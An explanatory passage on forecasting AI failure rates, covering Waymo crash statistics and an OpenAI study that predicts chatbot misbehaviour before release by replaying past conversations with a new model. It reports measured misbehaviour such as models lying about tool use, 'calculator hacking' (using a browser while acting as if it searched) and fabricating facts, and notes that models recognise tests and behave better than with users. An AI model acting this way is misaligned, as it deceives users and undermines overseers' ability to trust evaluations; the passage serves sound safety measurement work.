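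A change of surroundings causes a similar problem. Waymo's comparison covers cities that get little snow, and it includes only surface streets because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California halted Waymo's freeway service in November 2026. According to the company, the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The low crash rate on surface streets was no evidence of how the cars would handle freeway construction zones.

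### Forecasting a chatbot's failures before release

Crash counts come only after a release, but developers need an estimate beforehand. OpenAI has tried to provide one for its chatbots by replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
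2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another language model, the grader, count the known kinds.
4. After release, have the same grader count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The contexts are off-policy because the old model wrote the earlier replies, which influenced what users said next, but the new model writes the final reply, so that part is on-policy. The method therefore needs no importance weights, though it still assumes that the new model will be given similar contexts.

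The old version of the two-gate agent takes each risk with probability 0.05, so 5% of its logged episodes reach the second gate with one risk already taken. If the tester replays only the second choice with the new version, which takes each risk with probability 0.01, the forecast failure rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, because the new version also takes fewer risks at the first gate. In early experiments with chatbots, having the new model write several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

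The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to part of the company's traffic. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with self-harm and lying about the use of tools.

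The researchers registered initial forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

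| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, by far the largest error for that model. The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted a threefold increase.

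Across the three releases and 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is unsurprising because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 gave about the same typical error.

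The registered statistical test led to the same conclusion. The forecasts scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can be sure before release which categories they will affect.

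Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For prohibited content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the test predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the usual test seven times.

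The evidence that the simulation predicts exact rates better than the usual test is also modest. The forecasts registered before release did better in seven of nine categories, but a result at least that favourable would arise by chance about 13% of the time. For the revised forecasts, that probability was initially 0.6%. It rose to 4.7% when the researchers, after seeing the outcomes, found and corrected a mistake that had made the usual test look worse than it was. They therefore don't treat this result as confirmation.

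The same grader produced both the forecasts and the observed rates, so any false positives could inflate both. Close agreement between them shows that the method predicts the rate the grader will report, which can be well above the true rate when misbehaviour is rare.

### Where the errors came from

After release, the researchers could also replay GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This let them divide each error into two parts:

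forecast/observed = (forecast/own replay) × (own replay/observed),

where "own replay" is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers again in its own conversations. The forecast and the own replay use the same model in the same test environment, so the ratio between them shows the effect of off-policy contexts. The own replay and the observed rate involve the same model in the same kinds of conversation, so any difference beyond chance comes from the test environment.

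Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, replaying the policy's own contexts gives 20, and the observed rate is 80. The off-policy contexts then lowered the forecast by a factor of 2, and the test environment lowered it by another factor of 4. The two effects can also partly cancel. If the replay had given 160, the contexts would have lowered the forecast by a factor of 16 while the environment raised it by a factor of 2.

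The test environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so by that estimate the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed it.

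This result is encouraging for off-policy data, but it covers only a fairly small change of policy. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out within a few months of each other and served similar users. The researchers warn that people could use a model with major new abilities in ways that old conversations don't include.

The failure rate also changes while it is being measured. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between models. Users' requests may have changed, but OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during that time. As with Waymo's cars, one product name can refer to several policies. The researchers now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

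Replaying real conversations does reduce the error that arises when a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would with users, because it is then following a different policy. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

### Coding agents and public conversations

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a command's result depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the commands' results, and tested this on about 120,000 records of its employees' work with a coding agent.

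A third model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. Better simulation may remove much of the error that affected the chatbot forecasts, although this test didn't compare forecasts for a new model with its later behaviour.

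Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers can therefore use public conversations to estimate roughly how common a kind of misbehaviour is, but such conversations are a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

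### Rare failures and late evidence

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest making such failures more common in the sample and correcting for it, as in the importance sampling experiments on language models. They say this would still miss failures that arise only from new abilities that the old conversations don't bring out.

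Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If the search detects every kind that appears at least ten times, this rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The evidence for that assumption is weak because it comes from a single, fairly common kind, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. This was the only new kind the researchers know of in the period, and they found in retrospect that the search would have caught it before release.

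A popular chatbot might have 100 million conversations a day after release, so a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur about ten times a day. Those ten cases would be hard to find because the grader's false alarms would probably far outnumber them.

With cars, the failures are easy to notice but take far longer to accumulate. At the human rate of one fatal crash per 45 million miles, estimating the rate to within 10% would take about 4.5 billion miles. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so this would take more than 20 years at that pace, and about 100 fatal crashes would happen in that time. Reaching the same precision would take ten times as long if the cars were ten times as safe.

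A larger fleet would shorten the wait, but only if companies publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

People often act before they have a reliable failure rate. Teoh and colleagues point out that single crashes led to the shutdown of two driverless programmes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. One crash is very weak evidence of how often such crashes happen, but it can reveal a dangerous fault that earlier tests missed.
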